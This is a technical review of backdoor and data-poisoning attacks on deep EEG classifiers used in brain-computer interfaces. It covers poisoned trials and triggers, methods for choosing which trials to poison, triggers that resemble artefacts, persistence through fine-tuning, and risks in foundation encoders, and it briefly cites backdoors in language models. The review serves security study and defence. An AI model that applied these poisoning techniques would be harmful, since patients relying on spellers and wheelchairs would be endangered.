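# Backdoor and data-poisoning attacks on deep EEG models: triggers, stealth, clean accuracy and defences

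## EEG classifiers and what a backdoor does to them

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Machine-learning models classify segments of these recordings, for example to detect a seizure, distinguish imagined hand movement from imagined foot movement, or identify whether a letter is the one a person wants. Many of these models are part of a brain-computer interface, which turns brain signals into commands for a speller, a wheelchair or another device.

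A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a classifier, usually by adding altered recordings to the data someone else uses to train it. The poisoned model works as expected unless a recording contains a chosen pattern, the trigger, in which case it outputs the class the attacker picked. Computer-vision researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, and *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) extended the work to EEG. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021), earlier attacks on EEG models had altered only the signal at the time of use, not the training data.

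### From scalp voltages to trials

Each electrode supplies one channel, a voltage that an amplifier measures hundreds of times a second. The voltage is small, usually some tens of microvolts (millionths of a volt), because the skull weakens the brain's signal. A blink or a clenched jaw produces a larger voltage, and mains wiring in the room adds a hum at 50 or 60 Hz. Anything in the recording that does not come from the brain is an artefact. EEG therefore has a low signal-to-noise ratio, meaning that the brain activity researchers want is a modest part of what the electrodes pick up.

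The raw stream rarely goes straight into a classifier. A dataset that Lawhern, Solon and colleagues used in *EEGNet* (2016) illustrates the usual preparation. Volunteers watched two images a second while 64 electrodes recorded 512 samples per second. An EEG voltage is always a difference between two places, and re-referencing sets the second place. Here the researchers subtracted the average of the two earlobes. (Another common choice, subtracting the mean of all electrodes, erases any signal that is identical on every channel.) They then applied a band-pass filter that kept frequencies between 1 and 40 Hz, removing slow drift and most of the mains hum. Finally, they reduced the rate to 128 samples per second and cut out the one second that followed each image. Each resulting EEG trial is a labelled table of 64 rows and 128 columns, or 8,192 numbers, which the model classifies as one unit.

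Laboratories differ in how many electrodes they use, where they place them and how fast they sample the signal. *Professor X* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2024), which describes a later backdoor attack, lists these differences among the main obstacles to using one attack method on many EEG tasks.

### The tasks

Most of the backdoor experiments use a handful of tasks. In P300 detection, the model decides whether a trial contains a P300, a positive swing in voltage roughly 300 milliseconds after a person sees something rare that they were watching for. A P300 speller flashes the rows and columns of a grid of letters while the user stares at one letter. It then picks the letter where the row and column with the strongest P300s cross. Error-related negativity is a dip in voltage about 350 milliseconds after a person sees that the machine made a mistake, followed by a positive swing at about 500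 milliseconds. A model that detects it can flag a speller's last letter as wrong.

Motor imagery has no such landmark. When a person imagines moving a hand, rhythms at about 8–12 Hz and 18–26 Hz weaken over the movement areas on the opposite side of the brain. The model has to infer the imagined movement from this effect, which is weak and varies a lot between people. Emotion recognition assigns a trial to an emotional state, such as one evoked by a picture or film clip. Seizure-phase classification separates EEG during an epileptic seizure (the ictal phase) from EEG at other times. The classes can differ visibly because ictal EEG contains more spikes and sharp waves.

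### What a network does with a trial

EEGNet, the model in most of these experiments, is a small convolutional network, meaning that it slides short learned filters along its input. It is still in use: the study *EEG Emotion Recognition From AI-Generated Biodigital Architecture Images* (2026) relies on it. In the version with eight temporal filters and two spatial filters for each of them, the 64-by-128 trial passes through these steps:

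1. Eight filters, each half a second long, slide along every channel. Training turns each one into something like a band-pass filter, so the output is eight copies of the trial that emphasise different frequencies.
2. For each copy, two spatial filters take weighted sums across all 64 electrodes. Sixteen single time series remain, each tied to a frequency range and a pattern of scalp locations.
3. The network averages neighbouring samples in groups of four. Further filters summarise half a second of each series at a time, and a mixing step combines the sixteen summaries.
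4. Another round of averaging leaves 64 numbers, and a final layer converts them into a probability for each class.

For this task the whole network has 2,258 adjustable parameters.

Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the labels, so those filters can pick up any regular difference between the classes, not only the brain response the designer has in mind. In the image dataset, for example, volunteers pressed a button whenever they saw a target, so target trials contained traces of hand movement as well as a P300. When Lawhern and colleagues inspected a version of EEGNet with only four filters, one filter seemed to match the P300 and another showed activity over the left movement area (nearly all the volunteers were right-handed). On one test split, the full model reached an area under the curve of 0.905, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without the P300 filter,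 it still reached 0.875. The movement clue was harmless there, but a backdoor works by adding a clue that the attacker chooses.

DeepCNN (which Lawhern and colleagues call DeepConvNet) is a more general convolutional network, with 174,127 parameters on the same task. ShallowCNN has two convolutional layers and suits rhythms such as those of motor imagery. The traditional classifiers first compute useful combinations of electrode signals, then apply logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. For P300 and error detection, the first step is xDAWN, which strengthens the response to a stimulus. For motor imagery, it is common spatial patterns (CSP), which finds the combinations whose signal power differs most between two classes.

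### Two conditions on one model

Liu and colleagues define a backdoor through two conditions on a single classifier $f$. For every trial $x$ with true class $y$,

$$f(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f(T(x)) = c.$$

Here $T$ is the trigger function, which inserts the trigger into a trial, and $c$ is the target class. In the first EEG attack, $T$ added a train of short rectangular pulses called a narrow period pulse. In a multi-target attack, $T$ also takes the desired class as input, so that $f(T(c, x)) = c$ for every class $c$ and the attacker can choose the output for each trial.

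In practice, researchers take the first condition to mean that the poisoned model does about as well on ordinary trials as a clean model, which is the same kind of model trained without the attacker's trials. They can't require perfect accuracy, because no EEG model in this literature classifies every ordinary trial correctly. They measure the second condition by the attack success rate, the share of triggered test trials that the model assigns to the target class. Meng and colleagues compute it only on trials whose true class is something else, since a trial that already belongs to the target class could count as a success even if the trigger had no effect.

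The backdoor in one of their experiments met both conditions. EEGNet classified whether a speller had just made an error, using EEG from people who were not in its training data. The clean and poisoned models both scored 0.655 on ordinary trials. With the trigger added, the clean model classified 5.2% of the non-target trials as the target class, while the poisoned model did so for 76.8%.

A hospital or company that receives the model can check the first condition with recordings it held back from training. Checking the second directly requires knowing $T$, which only the attacker does.

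### Evasion attacks and ordinary poisoning

An evasion attack needs no access to the training data. The attacker computes a small disturbance of the input that makes an honestly trained model misclassify it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, did this to a P300 speller that used a traditional classifier. Before the attack, the speller got 91 of 100 letters right for one volunteer and 93 for the other. With the disturbance added, it produced the user's letter about 4–5% of the time and the attacker's letter 95% and 91% of the time. Random noise of the same energy barely changed the speller's accuracy, so the shape of the disturbance mattered.

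The shape of the disturbance in an evasion attack depends on the model, because the attacker has to find a weakness that is already there. In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses a pattern first and training creates a weakness to match, so the trigger can be simple. Meng and colleagues criticise earlier evasion attacks for requiring intricate waveforms, different on every channel, and knowledge of when a trial begins. Zhang and colleagues had removed part of this difficulty by preparing a fixed disturbance in advance, but in Meng and colleagues' view it still worked best when the attacker knew the starting time. A backdoor attacker, however, has to get altered trials into someone's training set.

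*Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) uses a filter that remixes the channels for both evasion and backdoor attacks. Applying the filter to the input of a clean model is evasion, but it becomes a backdoor attack if some training trials were also filtered, so that the model learned to associate the filter with a class. The filtered trial alone may not show which attack it is, so one has to know how the model was trained.

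Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, distinguish backdoors from data poisoning that only makes a model worse. An ordinary accuracy test has a fair chance of exposing a badly degraded model, but much less chance of exposing a backdoor, which is designed not to affect the result. Meng and colleagues, however, call their backdoor a "poisoning attack", so "poisoning" in a paper's title can mean either.

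### Where EEG differs from images

A person looking through photographs may notice an odd sticker used as a trigger, but Meng and colleagues argue that EEG offers no comparable check, because it is hard to judge by eye whether a signal is valid and users seldom look at the raw signals. They did not test this claim. It is plausible for a speller or a game, but less so for epilepsy, where specialists routinely read the traces. Liu and colleagues treat that expertise as a constraint on the attacker, because a trial full of spikes and sharp waves labelled "normal" would look wrong to a trained reader.

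Even a reader who notices something strange could mistake it for an ordinary artefact. Artefacts are so common that the image dataset described above lost 3 of its 18 volunteers to them and other noise. This helps an attacker whose trigger resembles interference, but a natural artefact of similar shape might also activate the backdoor and draw attention to it.

Even clean EEG models can have low accuracy. In the 2020 motor-imagery experiment, models had to distinguish imagined movements of the right hand from those of both feet. The classes were equally large, so guessing would score 0.5. On people not seen in training, clean EEGNet scored about 0.63, DeepCNN 0.61 and the CSP classifier 0.54. Lawhern and colleagues note that models tend to do better when they train on recordings from the same person. However, a person's EEG also drifts between sessions, and Bagley and colleagues list medication,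 electrode contact and the body's daily rhythm among the causes. A model's owner would therefore have several likelier explanations than a backdoor for a two-point drop in accuracy.

### Possible harms

For a person with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that progressively paralyses the body, a speller may be the only way to communicate. Meng and colleagues warn that an attacker could make it output wrong letters, or make it so frustrating that the user gives up on it. They also describe attacks that make wheelchairs and exoskeletons malfunction or carry the user into danger. A manipulated drowsiness monitor could raise the risk of a road accident, and manipulated tests of awareness could lead to misdiagnosis in patients with disorders of consciousness. The journal version by Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), also titled *EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces are Vulnerable to Backdoor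 Attacks*, repeats these examples.

These warnings concern attacks on such systems in general. The 2020 experiments behind them classified stored recordings from public datasets and did not involve steering a wheelchair. The harm from a wrong classification depends on how the device uses it. The speller that Zhang and colleagues attacked combined up to 180 decisions for each letter, so one triggered trial would probably not change the result. A constant trigger would mark every row and column as the wanted one, which would ruin the spelling but not let the attacker choose the letter. A wheelchair that acts on each decision immediately would be far more vulnerable to a single triggered trial.

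There seems to be no recorded backdoor attack on a brain-computer interface in everyday use. In their July 2026 survey, Bagley and colleagues describe only research demonstrations of attacks on these interfaces, and the real break-ins they cite involve other technology, such as network equipment and contactless access cards. This is only weak reassurance, because the survey is not a register of incidents and a successful backdoor would be hard to notice. In the survey's most physical demonstration, which did not use a backdoor, researchers transmitted radio signals through walls from about three metres away. The electrode wires picked up the signals like antennas, and the amplifier turned them into false brain signals that could override the user's own in a speller, a drone controller and a meditation program. Meng, Jiang and colleagues had proposed using electromagnetic interference near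 the electrodes to deliver a backdoor trigger, and the radio experiment makes that proposal more plausible.

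## How poisoned training and fine-tuning implant the trigger

A backdoor attacker must first get altered trials into the training data or altered parameters into the model, and later add the trigger to someone's EEG while the device is in use. Meng and colleagues call these steps backdoor creation and backdoor addition. This section covers creation, which depends on who can access the data or the model before the user does.

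### Who could poison what

A data contributor, such as a member of the recording team or a stranger who publishes a dataset, needs the least access. Meng and colleagues point out that people usually have to register before they download EEG data, so the publisher can find out who is using the poisoned set. *Active Poisoning* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) is based on this scenario, in which the attacker records genuine EEG, mixes in some poisoned trials and offers the whole set for download. The contributor chooses the trials and their labels but never sees the rest of the training data and doesn't know which network the developer will use.

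Developers have good reasons to accept such data. Bagley and colleagues note that labelled brain recordings are expensive to collect, and that teams without a neuroscience background rely on public datasets, which have no guarantee of integrity. A false record in an archive looks as legitimate as the records around it. In their view, it could enter later training sets for months or years before anyone noticed.

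An attacker can work in the processing chain between the electrodes and the model, for example by maintaining a filtering library or running a training service. The channel-remixing filter described earlier is an attack of this kind, because it acts during signal processing and not on the raw recording. Developers normally prepare training trials and live trials with the same code, so a single compromised step could both plant the backdoor and add the trigger. Federated learning opens another entry point. Hospitals train a shared model without pooling their recordings, and each sends only updates to the model's parameters. Bagley and colleagues warn that a malicious participant's updates can look just like the ordinary variation caused by differences between hospitals' data.

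The publisher of a pre-trained model controls its parameters directly. The user can examine how the model behaves but usually cannot check every recording used to train it.

### What training minimises

Poisoned data work through ordinary training. Suppose the developer has $N$ clean trials $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and the attacker contributes $P$ further trials $\tilde{x}_j$, each with the trigger inserted by $T$ and labelled as the target class $c$. Training then looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

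$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N+P}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{P}\ell\big(f_\theta(T(\tilde{x}_j)),\,c\big)\right].$$

The loss $\ell$ is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. The training program receives one list of $N+P$ labelled trials and lowers the average loss over all of them, so the developer doesn't see two separate sums.

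If every trial in the second sum really belongs to a class other than $c$, a model that uses only the brain signal will fail to predict the assigned label $c$, and it can't correct these errors without losing accuracy on similar clean trials. A model that also detects the trigger can fit the trials in both sums by predicting $c$ when the trigger is present and using the brain signal when it is absent.

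The trigger is often easier for a model to detect than the brain response. The brain response varies so much that EEGNet scored only 0.655 on error detection, while the trigger has nearly the same shape and always the same label in every poisoned trial. Clean trials rarely provide counterexamples unless natural interference resembles the trigger.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out this effect exactly for a very small model,

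$$f(x)=w^\top x+\frac{\beta}{2}\,(u^\top x)^2+b.$$

The first term is a weighted sum of the inputs, as in a linear classifier. The squared term measures how far an input extends along a direction $u$, and $b$ is a constant. The training data form two bell-shaped clusters, one for each class. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of one class, shifts those points by a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction (the trigger) and gives them the other label.

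On clean data, training sets $\beta$ to zero, so the squared term has no effect. Poisoned data make $\beta$ negative. Once $u$ has adapted to the trigger, the squared term, which Seddik and Seddik call a trigger detector, assigns inputs with a large shift along $u$ to the target class. Accuracy on clean points changes only in proportion to $\pi^2$, because the first-order effects on the two classes cancel.

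The detector also lets the attack succeed with a weaker trigger when few training points are poisoned. As the poisoned fraction $\pi$ shrinks, the trigger strength needed for a given attack success rate grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ for a model without the squared term, but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ for a model that has learned the trigger direction. An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many points therefore needs a trigger ten times stronger in the first case, but only about three times stronger in the second. In a test based on images of handwritten 3s and 8s, with 1% of one class poisoned, the attack success rate was 97% with the squared term and 15% without it.

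Their formula also allows a rough check on the idea that weak brain signals help the attacker. For a model that learns features,

$$\alpha\propto\left(\frac{\kappa}{(1-\kappa)\,\pi}\right)^{1/4},\qquad \kappa=\frac{S\,\big(S+\Phi^{-1}(a)\big)}{1+2S^2},$$

where $a$ is the attack success rate the attacker wants, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\Phi(S)$ is the clean accuracy. One of their examples has a clean accuracy of 0.93. Replacing that with EEGNet's 0.655 lowers the strength needed for 90% success by about a quarter. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, since EEG trials don't form two neat clusters and Seddik and Seddik tested the theory only on synthetic and image data.

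### One person supplies the poison

In the first EEG backdoor experiment, by Meng and colleagues, the error-related dataset contained 340 trials from each of 16 people. In each run, the researchers picked one person at random as the source of the attacker's poisoned trials. Of the other 15 people, 14 supplied the clean training data and one supplied the test trials. The researchers rotated the test person until each of the 15 had taken a turn (leave-one-subject-out), then repeated everything ten times with a newly drawn poison supplier.

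The researchers removed some trials from the larger class in the training participants' data and set aside a fifth of the trials to decide when to stop training. This left about 2,200 clean trials. They then added about 220 trials from the participant who supplied the poisoned data, all carrying the trigger and labelled "good feedback", meaning the speller had made no mistake.

The 2020 preprint defines the poisoning rate as the number of poisoned trials divided by the number of clean training trials, which gives 10%. Poisoned trials make up 9.1% of the combined set. The table gives both rates for the preprint's three datasets.

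| Dataset | People | Clean training trials | Poisoned trials | Poisoned ÷ clean | Poisoned ÷ combined | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-related | 16 | about 2,200 | about 220 | 10% | 9.1% | 150 |
| Motor imagery | 14 | 1,664 | 160 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 130 |
| P300 | 8 | about 5,800 | about 580 | 10% | 9.1% | 70 |

This design makes the attack fairly hard, because the trigger must work on a person who supplied neither the clean training data nor the poison. All the poisoned trials come from one person who contributes no clean trials, so a network could lower its loss by learning to label that person's EEG as good feedback and ignoring the trigger. This is a real possibility, because EEG identifies people well enough for Bagley and colleagues to treat it as a biometric. Success on other people's trials shows that the networks did learn the trigger, but they might have learned it more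 efficiently from poison spread over several people.

At the middle of three trigger strengths, the attack success rate on the error-related data was 95.1% for DeepCNN and 87.1% for the traditional xDAWN classifier, compared with 76.8% for EEGNet. On motor imagery it was 88.0% for DeepCNN and 56.3% for EEGNet, but only 20.3% for the traditional CSP classifier. According to Seddik and Seddik's theory, simple linear methods should be more resistant. CSP was, but xDAWN followed by logistic regression, which is nearly linear, was easier to backdoor than EEGNet, so the features a classifier computes before its final decision evidently matter too.

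### False labels and true labels

The label on a poisoned trial affects how strongly the trial trains the network to rely on the trigger. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker takes a trial from another class, adds the trigger and relabels it as the target class. The brain signal no longer matches the label, so the trigger is the most useful remaining feature for predicting it. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to trials that already belong to the target class and keeps their true label. A model that classifies the brain signal correctly already has a low loss on these trials, so learning the trigger reduces the loss only slightly.

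*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that techniques developed for false labels fail when the labels are true, and describes three ways around the problem. An attacker can use a stronger trigger, craft examples whose internal representation in the network collides with that of other examples (feature collision), or suppress the features that normally identify the class so that the network has to rely on the trigger. Poisoning with true labels, known as clean-label poisoning, takes more work but is stealthier, because someone who checks labels against recordings will find no mismatch. It also suits an attacker who can submit recordings but can't control how others label them.

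EEG may narrow the gap between the two methods. If a model classifies only two thirds of ordinary trials correctly, many correctly labelled trials still produce a high loss, and learning a trigger that always accompanies the target class would help reduce it. Learning the trigger would reduce the loss much less for an image classifier that is right 99% of the time. This is an inference from the training objective, and testing it would require running both methods on the same EEG data at the same poisoning rate.

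The 2020 experiment mixed correctly and falsely labelled poisoned trials, so its results can't show how much each kind contributed. The subject who supplied the poisoned motor-imagery trials had 80 right-hand and 80 both-feet trials, and Meng and colleagues labelled all 160 "both feet". Half of the poisoned trials therefore had false labels. In later EEG work that Bagley and colleagues describe, the poisoned trials keep their true labels and differ from clean ones only in their frequency content.

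### Poison in the fine-tuning data

Few EEG systems can rely on a model trained once for everybody, so developers often fine-tune a model trained on many people by continuing to train it on a smaller dataset from the new user or task. They can update every parameter (full fine-tuning), or freeze the network and train only a simple classifier on its output (a linear probe). As a compromise, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and trains small additional matrices alongside them.

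Poisoned fine-tuning data act through the same objective as before, but training starts from pretrained parameters and $N$ is much smaller, so a few altered trials can be a large share of the data. In one motor-imagery dataset that Jiang and colleagues used, a fifth of a person's trials was about 29, so two poisoned trials would make up about 7% of a fine-tuning set that size.

A recent measurement of this route comes from genomics, so it can serve only as a comparison. *Poisoning the Genome* (Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Evo 2, a foundation model that generates DNA sequences. The trigger was a particular 19-letter DNA sequence, and the attack succeeded if the model followed it with 520 As.

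The poisoning rate in this study is a share of one subset, the training sequences that contained a certain kind of protein-binding site. Poisoning 5% of that subset made the backdoor activate on 11.8% of triggered prompts, and poisoning 10% made it activate on 76.0%. These doses were 1.72% and 3.44% of all 50,000 training sequences. The model never produced the attacker's output for clean prompts, but natural sequences that nearly matched the trigger activated the backdoor in up to 32% of cases at the highest dose. Artefacts that resemble an EEG trigger might also activate a backdoor by accident, but a DNA sequence generator and an EEG classifier differ too much for the percentages to carry over.

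Freezing the pre-trained model doesn't protect the user from bad fine-tuning labels. In another test, Koilakos and colleagues froze the DNA model and trained a classifier on its output to recognise harmful variants of the BRCA1 gene. They flipped the labels for all variants in one region of the gene, and the area under the curve for that region fell from 0.849 to 0.415, which is worse than guessing. This was not a backdoor, since it involved no trigger.

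### Poison in other people's recordings

Jiang and colleagues studied backdoors in transfer learning, which uses recordings from earlier people (the source subjects) to build a model for a new person, so that the new person spends less time on calibration. The model may inherit a backdoor from the source subjects' data even if the developer fine-tunes it on clean recordings from the new person.

Before training, the developer makes the recordings more comparable with Euclidean alignment. For each person, the developer computes an average covariance matrix from the trials $X_n$. The matrix describes how strongly the channels vary and how they vary together, and the developer uses it to rescale every trial:

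$$\bar{R}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}X_nX_n^\top,\qquad \hat{X}_n=\bar{R}^{-1/2}X_n.$$

Afterwards, each person's average covariance matrix is the identity matrix, so differences in overall signal strength and channel correlation largely disappear. The new person's trials go through the same step, which needs no labels.

The attacker poisons the source data before the developer aligns it, so the trigger has to survive the transformation. The algebra explains why it can. If the attacker adds the same pulse $p$ to all channels, the aligned trial is

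$$\bar{R}^{-1/2}(X+\mathbf{1}p)=\bar{R}^{-1/2}X+(\bar{R}^{-1/2}\mathbf{1})\,p,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Alignment changes how strongly the pulse appears on each channel, and it does so differently for each person, but the rhythm of the pulse over time stays the same.

#### Choosing which trials to poison

The 2020 study had drawn its poisoned trials at random. Jiang and colleagues asked whether an attacker could do better by selecting them, and borrowed ideas from active learning, a field that looks for the most useful examples to label. All their candidates were non-target trials that would receive a false label. They compared random choice with six rules:

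- Maximum diversity picks the trials that lie farthest from their nearest neighbour, so that the trigger appears across a wide range of EEG.
- Representativeness and diversity groups the trials into as many clusters as there are trials to poison, and takes the one closest to each cluster's centre. This avoids the outliers that maximum diversity tends to favour.
- Minimum uncertainty first trains a model on the source data, then picks the non-target trials that it classifies most confidently.
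- Minimum model change picks the trials that, with their true label, would alter the model's parameters least.
- Two combined rules add the diversity score to the uncertainty score or to the model-change score.

The original justification for minimum model change is that if trials with little influence can create a backdoor, more influential ones will respond to it as well. The formula for model change suggests a simpler reason. For a two-class model that outputs a probability $f(x)$ for the target class, the change caused by a trial is roughly $(f(x)-y)\,x$. A confidently classified non-target trial has $f(x)$ near 0, so with its true label, $y=0$, it barely changes the model. With the false label, $y=1$, the magnitude of $f(x)-y$ is almost as large as it can be. The rule therefore selects trials that become very influential once the attacker relabels them. Minimum uncertainty selects much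 the same trials, because both rules favour those far from the boundary between the classes.

#### Results at a 5% poisoning rate

The experiments covered P300 detection (8 people), error-related negativity (16 people) and two motor-imagery datasets of left-hand and right-hand movement (9 and 7 people). Each person in turn served as the new user, with the others as source subjects, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure five times. They poisoned 5% of all source trials by altering existing ones, whereas the attacker in the earlier study added extra trials.

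They also scored success differently, counting only non-target trials that the model classified correctly without the trigger, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable.

The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over the four datasets. The number after each arrow is the rate after full fine-tuning on clean trials from the new user.

| How the attacker chose trials | EEGNet | DeepCNN | ShallowCNN |
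|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 1.8 | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| At random | 82.8 → 47.7 | 68.1 → 18.1 | 27.0 → 4.7 |
| Maximum diversity | 87.4 → 59.2 | 82.8 → 33.7 | 50.6 → 15.3 |
| Representativeness and diversity | 89.0 → 61.1 | 86.4 → 34.0 | 57.9 → 24.2 |
| Minimum uncertainty | 91.2 → 63.1 | 86.6 → 37.8 | 46.1 → 26.9 |
| Minimum model change | 92.3 → 66.7 | 88.5 → 38.1 | 48.8 → 30.4 |
| Uncertainty plus diversity | 92.6 → 68.2 | 89.0 → 43.7 | 61.9 → 37.6 |
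| Model change plus diversity | 92.7 → 68.7 | 88.9 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 37.2 |

Before fine-tuning, selection beat random choice in 71 of the 72 combinations of rule, dataset and network. The exception was maximum diversity with EEGNet on P300 data, where the attack succeeded 80.9% of the time, against 83.2% with random choice. The gain varied a lot. On the first motor-imagery dataset, random poisoning of EEGNet already succeeded 96.6% of the time, which left little to improve. On the second, selection raised the success rate against ShallowCNN from 33.1% to as much as 92.6%. The advantage shrank as the poisoning rate rose towards 10%. Average accuracy on ordinary trials stayed within 1.2 points of that of the clean models.

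ShallowCNN resisted best on average. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it has too little capacity to remember the trigger, but EEGNet is also very small and learned the trigger most readily. The kind of feature each network computes may be a better explanation.

An attacker would not normally know which network the developer plans to use, and two of the rules need a model to rank the trials. The researchers therefore selected trials with one network and trained another, this time poisoning 10% of the source data. The attack success rate remained far above that of clean models in every pairing. However, poisoning randomly chosen trials also easily beats clean models, so this result does not show that the benefit of selection carries over between networks. The mismatched pairs would have to beat random selection to show that.

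The rules also differed in how evenly they drew on the source subjects. On P300 data, random choice took about the same number of trials from each person, whereas maximum diversity and the two model-based rules took more from some people than from others. The poison in a downloaded dataset may therefore be concentrated in a few people's recordings, and someone who inspects only an average over the whole set could miss it.

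#### Clean fine-tuning and data augmentation

To test fine-tuning, Jiang and colleagues gave the developer correct labels for 20% of the new user's trials and retrained the entire network on them. The backdoor weakened in every network but often survived. EEGNet's average attack success rate fell from 82.8% to 47.7% with random poisoning, but was still 68.7% after retraining with the best selection rule.

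The rate after fine-tuning varied widely between datasets. For EEGNet and the rule that combines model change with diversity, it was 90.4% on the first motor-imagery dataset, 82.3% on the second, 80.1% on the error-related data and only 21.9% on P300. The paper suggests that fine-tuning more easily masks a weak trigger, and the trigger was weakest on P300 data. The amount of clean data may also explain the difference. A fifth of one person's trials was roughly 29 and 40 for the two motor-imagery datasets, 68 for the error-related data and 660 for P300. The backdoor nearly disappeared where the developer had by far the most clean trials, so it may have survived elsewhere partly because there was so little retraining.

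Data augmentation, which adds modified copies of training trials to make a model more robust, offered no consistent protection. The researchers tried adding noise, rescaling signals, shifting frequencies and weakening channels. On P300 data, adding noise raised the attack's success rate against ShallowCNN under random poisoning from 31.8% to 56.6%. Frequency shifting reduced the rate for DeepCNN on the same data from 79.0% to 48.6%, perhaps because it alters the trigger's rhythm. In every case, the original poisoned trials stayed in the training set alongside the modified copies.

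Changing the task weakened the backdoor much more. The source subjects imagined left-hand and right-hand movement, while the new user imagined moving the tongue or the right hand. Even with 20% of the source data poisoned, no selection rule achieved more than 29.1%. The alignment method for this case transforms each class with its own matrix, and Jiang and colleagues think this distorted the trigger so much that its training and test versions no longer matched.

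### A backdoor in a downloaded encoder

EEG foundation models such as LaBraM, CBraMod, REVE and BIOT are large encoders pre-trained on many EEG recordings so that others can fine-tune them for their own tasks. A backdoor planted in such an encoder could spread to every system built on it. Bagley and colleagues describe public checkpoints (the files that hold a model's parameters), including LaBraM's, as part of a "currently unaddressed attack surface". A search of the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2026 found no backdoor experiment on an EEG foundation model, but it could have missed studies that appeared only in journals or elsewhere.

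The nearest experiment, *SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026), is an evasion attack. It assumes that the attacker has the public encoder and a small set of labelled trials for the same task, but no access to the private model built from that encoder. The attack averages the encoder's outputs on the labelled trials for each class, then computes small disturbances that move a trial away from the average of its true class. Across three tasks and four encoders, these disturbances misled the private models, including ones in which every parameter had been fine-tuned. A fine-tuned model can therefore keep enough of its public starting point for an attacker to exploit. A planted weakness might persist in the same way, but the experiment did not test backdoors, since nobody had tampered with the encoders.

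How long a backdoor in a pretrained encoder persists would depend on what users do with the encoder. A linear probe leaves the encoder unchanged, so any backdoor inside it stays intact, although the new classifier must still map the triggered output to the class the attacker wants. Full fine-tuning on clean data could weaken the backdoor. *EEG-FM-Compass* (2026), a benchmark of EEG foundation models, reports that most of them needed full fine-tuning to perform well. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026), by contrast, reports that full fine-tuning came within one percentage point of a linear probe in 10 of 12 comparisons. Users with results like these would have little reason to spend the extra computing time, and would leave the encoder as they downloaded it.

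The same study found that the person's identity dominates what the frozen encoders represent, and that their first few layers make it readable by a linear classifier. Identity, like a constant trigger, is a regular feature of the recording that is unrelated to the task, so even a clean encoder might pass a trigger on to a classifier trained on poisoned data.

Research in other fields offers some guidance on whether backdoors survive retraining. Jiang and colleagues recount that in image classification, backdoors could survive when users retrained only the last layer, while retraining the whole model on clean data almost eliminated them. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), however, describes earlier attacks on language models that altered the weights layer by layer so that the backdoor persisted through later fine-tuning, and others that succeeded without knowledge of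 the user's task.

An attacker could also poison the recordings used for pre-training, so that the encoder's developers unknowingly train the backdoor into it. Even a huge pre-training set may not dilute the poison enough to prevent this. Bagley and colleagues cite research on language models in which the number of poisoned examples needed stayed nearly constant as the models and datasets grew. They advise developers to assume that the same holds for large brain-signal models until someone shows otherwise.

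The DNA study also covered pre-training, where the choice of trigger could determine whether the backdoor worked. Koilakos and colleagues trained two models on poisoned sequences and tried three triggers on each. In five of the six combinations, the backdoor became reliable by the time poisoned sequences made up about 1% of the training data, but in the sixth it never worked. The model in that case reads DNA in blocks of six letters, and the trigger's last block was the third most common in the training set. It occurred about 31 million times in ordinary sequences and roughly 27,000 times in poisoned ones, so the ordinary examples kept the model from learning the false association. If EEG models behave similarly, a trigger that closely imitates a very common artefact would be hard to notice but also hard to implant, because clean trials from every class would contain something like it.

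## Triggers that resemble interference and artefacts

The earliest EEG triggers are simple waveforms added to the recording. Meng and colleagues chose one that they expected people to mistake for ordinary electrical interference. Such a trigger is more likely to go unnoticed if it resembles the usual artefacts in the recordings. It is also more practical if the backdoor still responds when the trigger changes somewhat between training and use.

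### What artefacts look like

The front of the eye is electrically positive relative to the back, so when the eyelid slides over it in a blink, electrodes on the forehead record a large, slow wave, often of 100 microvolts or more. Muscle activity looks more like noise, because many fibres fire at slightly different moments. The heart's voltage spreads through the neck and reaches the scalp as a small, regular spike. An electrode pop occurs when one electrode's contact with the skin suddenly changes, for instance because a wire moved. Mains hum comes from the electric and magnetic fields around cables and appliances.

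| Artefact | Shape over time | Frequencies | Place on the scalp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blink | A smooth bump of roughly 0.2–0.4 seconds, at irregular intervals | Mostly below about 5 Hz | Largest above the eyes, fading towards the back |
| Muscle activity | A ragged burst that lasts as long as the tension | Broad, from about 20 Hz to several hundred | Strongest near the jaw, forehead or neck muscles |
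| Heartbeat | A sharp spike of about 0.1 seconds, roughly once a second | Broad, mostly below 40 Hz | Many channels, often with opposite signs on the left and right |
| Electrode pop | A sudden jump followed by a slower return | Broad, strongest at low frequencies | One channel, or all of them if the reference electrode is at fault |
| Mains hum | A steady sine wave | 50 or 60 Hz, sometimes with multiples | Many channels, at uneven strength |

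The usual 1–40 Hz band-pass filter removes most of the power-line hum and the higher-frequency muscle noise, but leaves blinks and heartbeats largely intact. A trigger that imitates hum too closely would therefore be filtered out before it reached the model.

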